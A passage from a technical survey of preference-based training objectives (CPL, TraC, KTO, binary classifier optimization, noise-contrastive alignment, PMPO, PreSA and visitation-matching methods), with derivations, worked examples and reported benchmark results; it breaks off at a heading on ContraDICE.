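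The source of the pairs made a difference in the SLiC-HF experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. Training was stable when they instead sampled candidates from the model itself and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, to sort them into pairs. Raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained on these pairs to those from a 6-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, 66% to 34%. However, the preferred summaries were about four words longer, and the two models did about equally well at matched lengths.

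### Preferences as judgements of regret

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, but two clips of a robot may start in different places, and what happens after a clip ends can matter more than any reward within it. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, extends DPO's approach to such tasks by changing the assumption about what people compare.

If people compare clips by their summed rewards, as is usually assumed, two clips that miss a goal tie even if only one moves towards it. Hejna and colleagues instead use a model from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), who proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge regret, the value lost by not acting optimally. Let V*(s) be the expected future reward from state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) the expected future reward if that policy first has to take action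 a. The difference, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages.

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, that each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, and that the robot starts five steps away. On the best path, the reward comes on the fifth step, after four steps of delay, so the starting value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A clip that moves two steps closer is still on the best path and has zero regret. After a clip that moves two steps away, the robot needs seven more steps, so the reward comes on the ninth step and is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430 from the start. The regret is the difference, 0.226. The regret model therefore assigns a higher preference probability to the clip that moves towards the goal, whereas a comparison of summed rewards gives both clips the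 same probability.

Summed rewards can also favour the wrong clip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape slightly lowers the second car's reward, but the first car has not yet been penalised, so the clip of the car about to crash scores higher.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world game. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed rewards did, and policies learned with the regret model matched people's interests better. They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences generated by summed rewards do not guarantee this. The regret model relies on people recognising optimal behaviour, which is doubtful when the rater is not an expert.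 It also relies on people preferring a good decision to a lucky one, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked.

A developer who fits summed rewards to preferences that actually follow regret will learn the optimal advantage and mistake it for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The mistake need not ruin the policy, since Hejna and colleagues proved that the exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the same optimal policy as the true reward. But the reinforcement-learning stage is then unnecessary, because the learned score already identifies the best action at each step.

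### Deriving contrastive preference learning

CPL skips that stage by writing the advantage in terms of the policy. It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus of −α log π(a | s) at every step for acting unpredictably. In each state, the optimal policy maximises the average of Q*(s, a) − α log π(a | s). This is the problem already solved for DPO, with Q* as the reward, α in place of β and no reference policy, so the solution has the same form:

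π*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

The state's value V*(s) is the maximum itself, which equals α log Z(s). Substituting this for Z(s) and taking logs gives

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a | s)

With a finite set of actions, this advantage is never positive, because V* includes the bonus for randomness, which the policy loses by committing to a single action.

Putting α log π in place of the advantage in the regret model gives a loss on pairs of clips:

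−log σ( α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the robot example. Each clip's score is the discounted sum of its actions' log-probabilities, and training raises the preferred clip's score above the other's. There is no unknown constant to cancel, so the two clips can start in different states. DPO can't compare answers to different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which every clip is a single action, both clips start in the same state, and a penalty for leaving the reference policy replaces the bonus for randomness. They also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model.

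### Policies that the comparisons cannot separate

Real datasets are finite, so many policies share the lowest loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which the data compare only the first two actions and each wins half the time. Any policy that gives those two equal probability is optimal. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second policy mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. The unlabelled response in the three-response case could likewise receive most of the probability without raising the loss.

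In the general version, all the policy's log-probabilities form one long vector, and each comparison is a row of a matrix X, with γᵗ for each step of the preferred clip, −γᵗ for each step of the other, and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends only on X times the vector, so adding anything in the null space of X to the vector leaves the loss unchanged. There are usually far more state–action pairs than comparisons, so the null space is large. Probabilities must still add up to 1 in each state, but the probabilities of actions that never appear in the data can change to keep the total at 1.

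Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising both clips' log-probabilities by the same amount then lowers the loss slightly, which breaks the tie in favour of actions that appear in the data. In the three-action example with α = 1, both policies have a loss of 0.69 without the fix. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that sticks to the two judged actions and 1.43 for the one that favours the unjudged action. A drawback is that the fix also puts some pressure on the policy to keep rejected actions likely.

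### Robot-arm results from 2024

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer or picking an object from a bin. They trained policies to a success rate of roughly 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes of each task, and cut the recordings into clips of 64 steps. The comparisons came from an expert policy's estimates of regret, not from people. The main rival, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same comparisons and then optimised it by offline reinforcement learning. A simpler baseline imitated all the clips and then only the preferred ones. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates were:

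| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 clips, every pair compared, state readings | 51.3% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| 2,500 clips, every pair compared, camera images | 53.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| 20,000 clips, 10,000 comparisons, state readings | 51.4% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| 20,000 clips, 10,000 comparisons, camera images | 53.9% | 64.9% | 65.4% |

CPL clearly beat imitation in every setting. It beat P-IQL by a large margin only with state readings, and the margin almost vanished with images and sparse comparisons. However, CPL trained on images in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million.

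The test favoured CPL in some ways. The labels followed the regret model that CPL assumes, and the scores come from the peak of each learning curve, which helps a supervised method that would later overfit. The labels were also less reliable than the word "expert" implies. Hejna and colleagues tried four ways of estimating regret that are equivalent in theory, and in the four tasks they compared, any two agreed on 44% to 74% of comparisons.

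Results with real human preferences were mixed. On recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper, CPL scored 109 against 89 for P-IQL, but on one set of recordings of a two-legged walker it scored 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker's labels may not reflect regret, because a single person produced them by following rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, since CPL depends on how the labeller thinks.

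### The link to contrastive learning

The losses of DPO and CPL have an older relative in statistics. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, fitted probability models by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The classifier has no parameters of its own beyond the model's. It calculates the probability that a sample x is real as

σ( log p_model(x) − log p_noise(x) )

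when real and noise samples are equally common. To classify well, the model has to give real data a high density and noise a low one. The method works even for models whose probabilities don't add up to 1, because the missing constant can be learned as one more parameter. DPO uses the same form of score, with the reference policy where the noise distribution was, but it classifies which of two responses won instead of judging each sample alone.

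InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced, extends the contest to N candidates, of which one is real. With a positive score f(x) for each candidate, the loss is

−log [ f(x⁺) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ) ], summed over all N candidates

With two candidates, this is the DPO loss if f = exp(β s(τ)) and the CPL loss if f is the exponential of a clip's discounted score. Hejna and colleagues extend CPL to full rankings by summing several such loss terms. The first compares the best clip with all the others, the second compares the second-best with those ranked below it, and so on.

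The optimal f(x) is proportional to the density of x under the real data divided by its density under the source of negatives. If the "good" responses are human text and the "bad" ones are samples from the reference policy, the optimal f for a pairwise loss is therefore proportional to p_human/π_ref. With β = 1, DPO's f is π/π_ref, so the optimal policy is p_human, the same target as in maximum-likelihood imitation. Ordinary preference data are different because both responses often come from the same model and only the label separates them.

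### Pairs without human labels

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) put this into practice in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*. To get a training signal about whole sequences without preference labels, they treated the true continuation of each text as the winner and created synthetic losers. Their loss is InfoNCE with DPO's scores.

They made losers in four ways: having the model write a continuation, taking the continuation from another example in the batch, resampling 15% of the true continuation's tokens independently, and cutting the true continuation short. In some runs they also ranked losers higher the more similar their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) were to the true continuation's. They used β = 5, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy. By the density-ratio argument, the optimum with model-written losers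 lies only about a fifth of the way from the reference policy to human text on a log scale.

The main test used 7,505 instructions with human-written responses from the Dolly dataset. GPT-3.5 compared the models' answers to other instructions with the human-written ones. For OpenLlama-3B, 200 steps of further imitation gave a win rate of 50.5%. The same number of steps using model-written responses as the losers gave 56.0%, and ranking those responses raised this to 64.3%. More than half the gain came from the ranking, which adds information about what makes an answer better. The smaller GPT2-XL improved less, from 47.1% to 50.6%.

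DPO scored 55.5% on OpenLlama-3B and 38.3% on GPT2-XL, but these scores give little evidence about how the two losses compare, because the DPO runs had one rejected answer per example while the main runs of the new method had eleven. The rejected answer in the DPO runs came from GPT-3.5, which was asked to write an unhelpful one. Feng and colleagues suspect that a single irrelevant answer gives only a weak signal, whereas a toxic or harmful one clearly shows what not to write.

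Results on open-ended text were weaker. Feng and colleagues trained OpenLlama-3B to continue Wikipedia passages from their first 15%, using continuations from other passages as negative examples. Its win rate was 45.5%, compared with 50.8% for the imitation model. The win rate reached 53.8% only when they averaged the two models' weights, with 90% of the average coming from the imitation model. They blame noisy negative examples, because such a short opening often doesn't determine what should follow.

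## Learning from separate labels: classifying trajectories as desirable or undesirable

A policy can be trained on unpaired labels, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, by classifying each trajectory as desirable or undesirable. The policy supplies the classifier's score. Gong and colleagues apply this idea to simulated control in a method called contrastive trajectory classification (TraC).

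### From recorded episodes to a loss

TraC labels recorded episodes by their total cost and reward. Every episode over the cost limit is undesirable, but the labels for safe episodes depend on the tasks. In SafetyGym, where simulated robots avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit, TraC labels the better half of the safe episodes desirable and the worse half undesirable. In BulletGym, a similar suite with shorter episodes, and in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it labels only unsafe episodes undesirable and the top half or quarter of the safe ones desirable.

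Each episode also has a weight. For a desirable episode with total reward v, it is

w = δ + (1 − δ) · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

With δ = 0.7, as in the main experiments, the best episode in the dataset has a weight of 1 and one halfway up the range has 0.85. Safe episodes labelled undesirable get more weight the lower their reward. Every unsafe episode has a weight of 1, because a high reward doesn't make up for breaking the cost limit. Two more factors, λ_d and λ_u, keep the larger set from dominating the smaller one.

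Gong and colleagues then clone the behaviour in the whole dataset, good and bad alike, and freeze the result as the reference policy. The trained policy starts from the same clone. Its score for an episode is

ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ α log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

This is the log-ratio score with a discount γ and a scale α. It follows from the regret model behind CPL, in which each term is the optimal advantage of one action. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability that the episode is desirable, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy:

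- for a desirable episode, −λ_d w log σ(ψ(τ))
- for an undesirable episode, −λ_u w log(1 − σ(ψ(τ)))

The classifier has no parameters besides the policy's, so it can improve only if the policy makes desirable episodes more likely and undesirable ones less likely. In the experiments, the log-probability of a recorded action is minus its squared distance from the policy's action. A desirable episode therefore scores well if the policy's actions are closer to the recorded ones than the clone's are. The sigmoid applies to the sum over the whole episode, so once an episode is classified correctly by a wide margin, the training signal shrinks at all of its steps together.

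A high score means that an episode is more likely than it was under the reference, but it can still be unlikely. Suppose training raises one episode's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and another's from 0.2 to 0.3. With α = γ = 1, the first scores 4.6 and the second 0.41, but the policy produces the second 3,000 times as often. Gong and colleagues describe an episode's log-probability as proportional to its score. This holds only for changes to a single episode, whose reference probability is fixed, not for comparisons between episodes.

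### Unlikelihood measured against a reference

With α = γ = 1, the sigmoid of the score simplifies to

q = π(τ) / (π(τ) + π_ref(τ))

If someone drew a trajectory from either the policy or the reference, with equal chances, q would be the probability that it came from the policy. This is the classifier in Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation. The penalty on an undesirable trajectory is then

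−log(1 − q) = log(1 + π(τ)/π_ref(τ))

This is the unlikelihood loss with q in place of the trajectory's own probability p. The substitution removes the main weakness of unlikelihood on whole sequences, which is its tiny force on improbable ones. Differentiating with respect to log π gives a force of π/(π + π_ref). The two policies are equal at the start of training, so the force is one half however improbable the sequence is. For a 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token, the starting force is 0.5, compared with 0.00003 under ordinary unlikelihood. The penalty still has a floor at zero, and the force fades as the response becomes rare relative to the reference, falling to about 0.01 at a hundredth of its reference probability. Other values of α multiply the starting force, so at TraC's setting of 0.1 or 0.2 it is 0.05 or 0.1.

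In the three-response case with equal weights, the loss separates two policies that DPO can't tell apart:

| | Good | Bad | Unlabelled | Loss on good | Loss on bad | Sum | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Policy B gives the good and bad responses half the probability that policy A does. Their ratio is the same, so the DPO loss is too. The classification loss, however, compares each response with its own fixed reference probability. Going from A to B lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.13, since that response was already well below its reference, but raises the loss on the good one by 0.34, as it falls from above its reference to below it. For a given gap between the two scores, the total classification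 loss is smallest when the good response's score is as far above zero as the bad one's is below.

### Results on 38 safe-control tasks

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on 38 tasks with three cost limits and three random seeds each. They scaled rewards and costs so that a cost below 1 is within the limit. The table gives average reward, then average cost. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model with safety constraints built in.

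| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitate safe episodes | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |

In all three suites, TraC earned the highest average reward of any method whose average cost was within the limit. Four other methods, all based on offline reinforcement learning, either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward. TraC exceeded the limit on four individual tasks, all in SafetyGym, while a simple baseline that imitates safe episodes exceeded it on seven. TraC outperformed this baseline by a large margin in MetaDrive but only modestly in SafetyGym, where it earned slightly more reward at a higher cost.

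Gong and colleagues also trained policies on only desirable or only undesirable episodes in three tasks. Undesirable episodes alone gave very low rewards, and a very high cost on one task, because pushing a policy away from bad actions doesn't teach it which actions to take instead. Desirable episodes alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs, but using both kinds worked best.

Two tests bear on how much the reference policy matters. Removing the cloning stage cut the average reward in BulletGym from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised the cost from 0.52 to 2.71. Using a uniform reference, which gives every action the same probability, left the average reward at 0.61 and raised the cost only to 0.99. Nearly all of that increase came from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, and the average cost of the other seven tasks did not change. Most of the damage in the first test may therefore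 have come from using an untrained network as the reference or starting point, rather than from losing the comparison with typical behaviour in the data.

### The constant that no longer cancels

DPO doesn't require computing β log Z, which is constant for a given prompt, because it cancels between the two responses in a pair. When each response is labeled separately, there is no second response to cancel it against.

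In the three-response case, the good, bad and unlabelled responses have rewards of 1, −1 and 0. With β = 1, their optimal scores are 0.857, −1.143 and −0.143. If the prompt were easier and every reward were two points higher, the constant would also rise by two and the optimal scores wouldn't change. A user might then give all three responses a thumbs-up, which usually means "good enough". Two of them should still have negative scores, because a score above zero means roughly "better than the reference usually does on this prompt". No policy can give every response a positive score, because all the probabilities would then be above their reference values and would add up to more than 1.

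TraC largely avoids this mismatch because it trains a separate policy for each task and labels each episode by comparing it with others from the same task. A chatbot's prompts vary far more, and methods for language models handle the constant in different ways.

### KTO: a moving threshold

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the threshold of zero with a moving one, z₀. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit matters less the further the outcome is from that point. With s for the log-ratio score, the losses are

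- desirable: λ_D [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]
- undesirable: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

The threshold z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, which is the average log-ratio score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. If training raises a good response's score through indiscriminate changes that also move the policy away from the reference, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves.

Sampling fresh responses to compute z₀ would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratio scores of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. The whole batch shares this threshold, so it can't vary by prompt, but it does make the loss depend on the absolute levels of the scores. With β = 1 and the exact KL divergence as the threshold, KTO's total loss is 0.66 for policy A and 0.75 for policy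 B.

KTO also changes the shape of the curve. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the examples that the policy gets most wrong. KTO's force, q(1 − q) when β = 1 and q is the sigmoid of s − z₀, peaks at 0.25 when s = z₀ and falls towards zero on either side. For a bad response 100 times as likely as it would be at the threshold, the force is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only 0.01 with KTO. This protects the policy from wrong labels, since an example that looks badly misclassified may be mislabelled. But KTO can learn little from hard examples that are labelled correctly.

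Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these choices on a 7-billion-parameter model, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 rated. The scores are percentages on the GSM8K mathematics problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
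| KTO, threshold fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a log σ curve, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The most informative run used only one response per prompt, and it beat DPO with half the data and no pairs. Changing the curve hurt performance more than removing the threshold did. However, the experiments used DPO's default learning rate unless otherwise stated, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times that rate. Curves with different gradients may need different learning rates, so comparing them at one rate may be unfair.

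KTO also worked with very uneven labels. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. They recommend KTO when feedback is naturally binary or very uneven, but expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions. *MR-Align* (2025) built on KTO's single-response labels to make reasoning models more factual.

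### Binary classifier optimization: a bound on the DPO loss

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, kept the cross-entropy loss and showed how it relates to DPO. Let a be the implicit reward of a good response and b that of a bad response to the same prompt. The two losses are

- DPO: log(1 + e^(b−a))
- cross-entropy: log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b)] = log(1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b)

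The cross-entropy has two positive terms that the DPO loss lacks, so it is always larger, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. These extra terms depend on a and b separately. They distinguish the two policies in the three-response case, where they sum to 1.0 for policy A and 1.5 for policy B.

Jung and colleagues treat these terms as an error to reduce. They subtract a shift δ from both rewards and prove that the best shift for a pair is the midpoint of a and b. Without pairs, they use the midpoint between the average reward of all good responses and that of all bad ones, which they track with a moving average. This improves the match with DPO but also brings back a weakness of DPO. With the midpoint of a and b as the shift, the loss depends only on the gap a − b, so it is 0.77 for both policy A and policy B. The dataset-wide shift has a similar flaw. If every score falls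 by the same amount, the shift falls by that amount too, and the loss doesn't change.

Another correction accounts for differences between the prompts that receive thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, but the bound requires both averages to cover the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to have come from the thumbs-up set, and use the odds to weight the thumbs-down examples. A disliked answer to a writing prompt then gets more weight than a disliked answer to a coding prompt.

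They tested both corrections on a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with GPT-3.5's. Plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons. The shift alone raised this to 13.8%, prompt weighting alone to 14.8%, and the two together to 16.2%. On two other datasets with mismatched prompts, KTO did not improve the same model. These results seem to conflict with the KTO experiments, where a logarithmic curve did badly even with a threshold. The models, data and benchmarks all differed, so neither curve is clearly better.

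Another problem with unpaired labels is that negative examples are often not wholly bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by subtracting an estimate of the good in these examples from the negative training signal.

### Noise-contrastive alignment: building the constant into the score

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the original form of noise-contrastive estimation, treating samples from the optimal policy as real data and samples from the reference policy as noise. The ideal classifier's score is log [π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)]. This equals the reward divided by the temperature, minus log Z, so training fits log Z as part of the score instead of cancelling it.

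Estimating the constant still takes several rated responses to each prompt, which makes the method unsuitable for isolated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Each of K responses has a weight wᵢ, calculated by a softmax over the rewards, and the loss is

−Σᵢ [ wᵢ log σ(β sᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−β sᵢ) ]

The first term raises each response's score in proportion to the response's weight. The second lowers all K scores equally, because the responses also serve as samples from the reference. At the start, a response's score therefore rises only if its weight exceeds 1/K.

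With one preferred and one rejected response, the weights are 1 and 0. When β = 1, the preferred response has an upward force of 1 − q and a downward force of q/2. These balance at q = 2/3, where its probability is twice its reference value. In the three-response case, the optimal probabilities are 0.4 for the good response, 0 for the bad one and 0.6 for the unlabelled one. DPO has no such optimum for the good response's probability.

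Chen and colleagues compared DPO with noise-contrastive alignment on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5% before training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after noise-contrastive alignment. Most of the gain from noise-contrastive alignment came from two sets of arithmetic word problems. A larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, fell from 56.3% to 50.1% with DPO and rose to 57.9% with noise-contrastive alignment. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred solutions, while noise-contrastive alignment raised it. This difference probably matters most when the preferred response is a correct solution. Chen and colleagues think DPO may still be better for general instruction-following.

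### PMPO: learning from one kind of label

TraC did poorly with only undesirable episodes. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives an objective that can train a policy on failures alone, called preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization (PMPO). It has no sigmoid and no threshold.

The target is the reference policy with its failures filtered out, so that each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(τ) times its chance of success. Fitting a policy to this target by maximum likelihood means maximising

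E_ref[ P(success | τ) · log π(τ) ]

where E_ref is an average over the reference's responses. With labelled successes, this is ordinary imitation of the good examples. But the chance of success is 1 minus the chance of failure, so the same quantity equals

E_ref[ log π(τ) ] − E_ref[ P(failure | τ) · log π(τ) ]

Apart from a constant, the first term is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). If a fraction f of the reference's responses are failures, dividing everything by f gives

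−E_fail[ log π(τ) ] − (1/f) · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This objective lowers the log-probability of failed trajectories, while the KL term preserves the probability of the reference policy's other behavior. The term is KL(reference ‖ policy), the same order as in maximum-likelihood imitation and the reverse of the usual reinforcement-learning penalty. Training needs only failed trajectories because the reference policy already produces successful ones.

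If the bad response is the only failure in the three-response case, then f = 0.3 and the KL weight is 3.33. The coefficient on the bad response's log-probability is −1 from the penalty and 3.33 × 0.3 = 1 from the KL term, so the two cancel. The remaining terms are maximised when the policy gives probability 0.286 to the good response, 0 to the bad one and 0.714 to the unlabelled one, which is the reference with the bad response removed and the others scaled up to sum to 1. With a smaller KL weight, the coefficient is negative and the objective improves without limit as the bad response's probability shrinks, as it does with the direct log p penalty. With a larger weight of 5, the policy still gives the bad response 12.5% of the time. The method also treats the unlabelled response as a success, which is harmless only if the reference's usual behaviour is acceptable.

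Abdolmaleki and colleagues mostly labelled the better half of a batch of samples as accepted and the worse half as rejected. That makes f one half and the theoretical KL weight 2, the value they used for training on rejections alone. In simulated control, such training needed a weight above 1 to work well, while training on accepted actions worked at any weight they tried, including zero. (For negative-only training on fresh samples, see "Training on the policy's own successes and failures".)

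One test used recorded data from robots stacking objects. A value function trained on 140,000 episodes labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as better than average (accepted) or worse (rejected). Imitating all the episodes earned a reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted actions earned 27. Imitating all the episodes while making the rejected actions less likely earned 77, and also training on the accepted actions raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect large, by including few good examples in the labelled part. Even so, the policy clearly learned more from failures than from successes in this test.

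The KL term needs an accurate estimate, and estimating it from samples would require many responses from the reference. For a language model, Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead calculate it exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary, and add up the results.

### Using pairs and labels together

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), first released in December 2025, presents PreSA, a method that learns from pairs of clips ranked by how well the agent did the task and from a separate safe or unsafe label on every clip. PreSA uses both because the rankings don't show whether either clip was safe and the labels don't measure task performance.

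PreSA minimises the CPL loss on the pairs, subject to a constraint on the labels:

average of σ( y(ψ(τ) − z) ) ≥ δ

Here y is +1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, ψ is the discounted log-ratio score, and z is the average score of the recorded clips. The constraint requires the policy, used as a classifier, to give the correct safety labels an average probability of at least δ. Training raises the constraint's weight while the policy falls short and lowers it once the policy does better than required. A higher δ makes the policy safer but lowers its reward. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

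The main tests used 10,000 pairs per task, with labels computed from the true rewards and costs. On 17 representative tasks, PreSA was the only method trained on this feedback whose average cost was within the limit in all three suites. Another baseline merged the two kinds of feedback into one label, marking a clip as good only if it was safe and preferred. It earned almost no reward, averaging at most 0.10 in each suite, partly because a preferred clip may be only slightly better than a poor alternative.

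PreSA traded reward for safety, averaging a reward of 0.28 and a cost of 0.29 on four BulletGym tasks. TraC, which had the true rewards and costs of whole episodes, averaged a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.46 on the same tasks in its own paper.

A smaller experiment used real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSA's drives safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on overall preferences and 63% for a method that first learned separate models of reward and cost. Each percentage comes from only 30 drives per task, so the gap between PreSA and CPL could easily be due to chance.

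## Matching the states that good demonstrators reach and avoiding those of bad ones

The losses described so far, including TraC's, score a policy by the probabilities it gives to recorded actions, not by where its actions would lead. Suppose a demonstrator drives a delivery robot along a road and never leaves it. A cloned policy copies the driving almost perfectly but has a 1% chance of swerving onto the verge at each step on the road. The data contain no steps on the verge, so training gives the policy no guidance there, and its behaviour-cloning loss is the same whether or not it returns to the road. A policy that never returns spends on average about 37% of a 100-step episode on the verge, while one that always returns on the next step spends about 1%.

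Foster and colleagues' results suggest that more demonstrations can fix this at a reasonable cost, but good demonstrations may be very scarce. An alternative is to compare policies by their state-visitation distributions:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The distribution d(s, a) is roughly the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by γ. The environment's dynamics cancel in the log-ratio score, but d depends on them, so d separates the two cloned policies. According to *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), recent imitation methods minimise a divergence between the policy's d and the demonstrator's because errors compound. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that matching states alone doesn't generally ensure similar behaviour, so the distribution should normally include actions.

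The standard example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier, or discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes this as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two visitation distributions, with a bonus for random behaviour. That divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Other divergences give other algorithms, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of divergence as the central question in this kind of imitation. GAIL needs fresh episodes from the policy throughout training, so it can't be used when only recorded data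 are available.

### The log density ratio as a reward

A classifier can also compare good demonstrations with bad ones. With equal numbers of both, its optimal output is c = d_good/(d_good + d_bad), as in noise-contrastive estimation, so its logit, log[c/(1 − c)], gives the log density ratio, log(d_good/d_bad). In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this logit to choose among a robot's candidate actions without retraining the policy.

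Suppose that good demonstrators of the delivery robot also stray occasionally, and ignore actions for simplicity:

| | Road | Verge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time, good demonstrations | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of time, bad demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Classifier's output | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Log density ratio | 0.41 | −1.39 |

Using the last row as a reward gives the robot 0.41 for each step on the road and −1.39 for each step on the verge, even though people labelled only whole episodes. The good demonstrators average 0.23 per step and the bad ones −0.31. A robot that never leaves the road averages 0.41, so a policy trained to maximise this reward can outperform the good demonstrators. However, a state gets a high reward whenever it is more common in good episodes than in bad ones, whether or not it helped the good episodes succeed (see "Which steps of a long trajectory get the credit or blame").

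Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, show that a policy's average reward under this scheme is

KL(d ‖ d_bad) − KL(d ‖ d_good)

For the robot that stays on the road, the two terms are 0.51 and 0.11. Tsao and colleagues add the log ratio to the usual reward for finishing a task, and update the classifier as the policy produces new successes and failures. They clip the ratio because its log is infinite wherever a state appears only in failures. They also prove that, with deterministic transitions and ratios computed from visit counts, a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises success. In fine-tuning π₀, a large robot-control model, the added reward made learning roughly twice as fast. (For other rewards learned from successes and failures, see "What these objectives share with reward models, and where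 they differ".)

### ContraDICE: close to the good data, far from the bad

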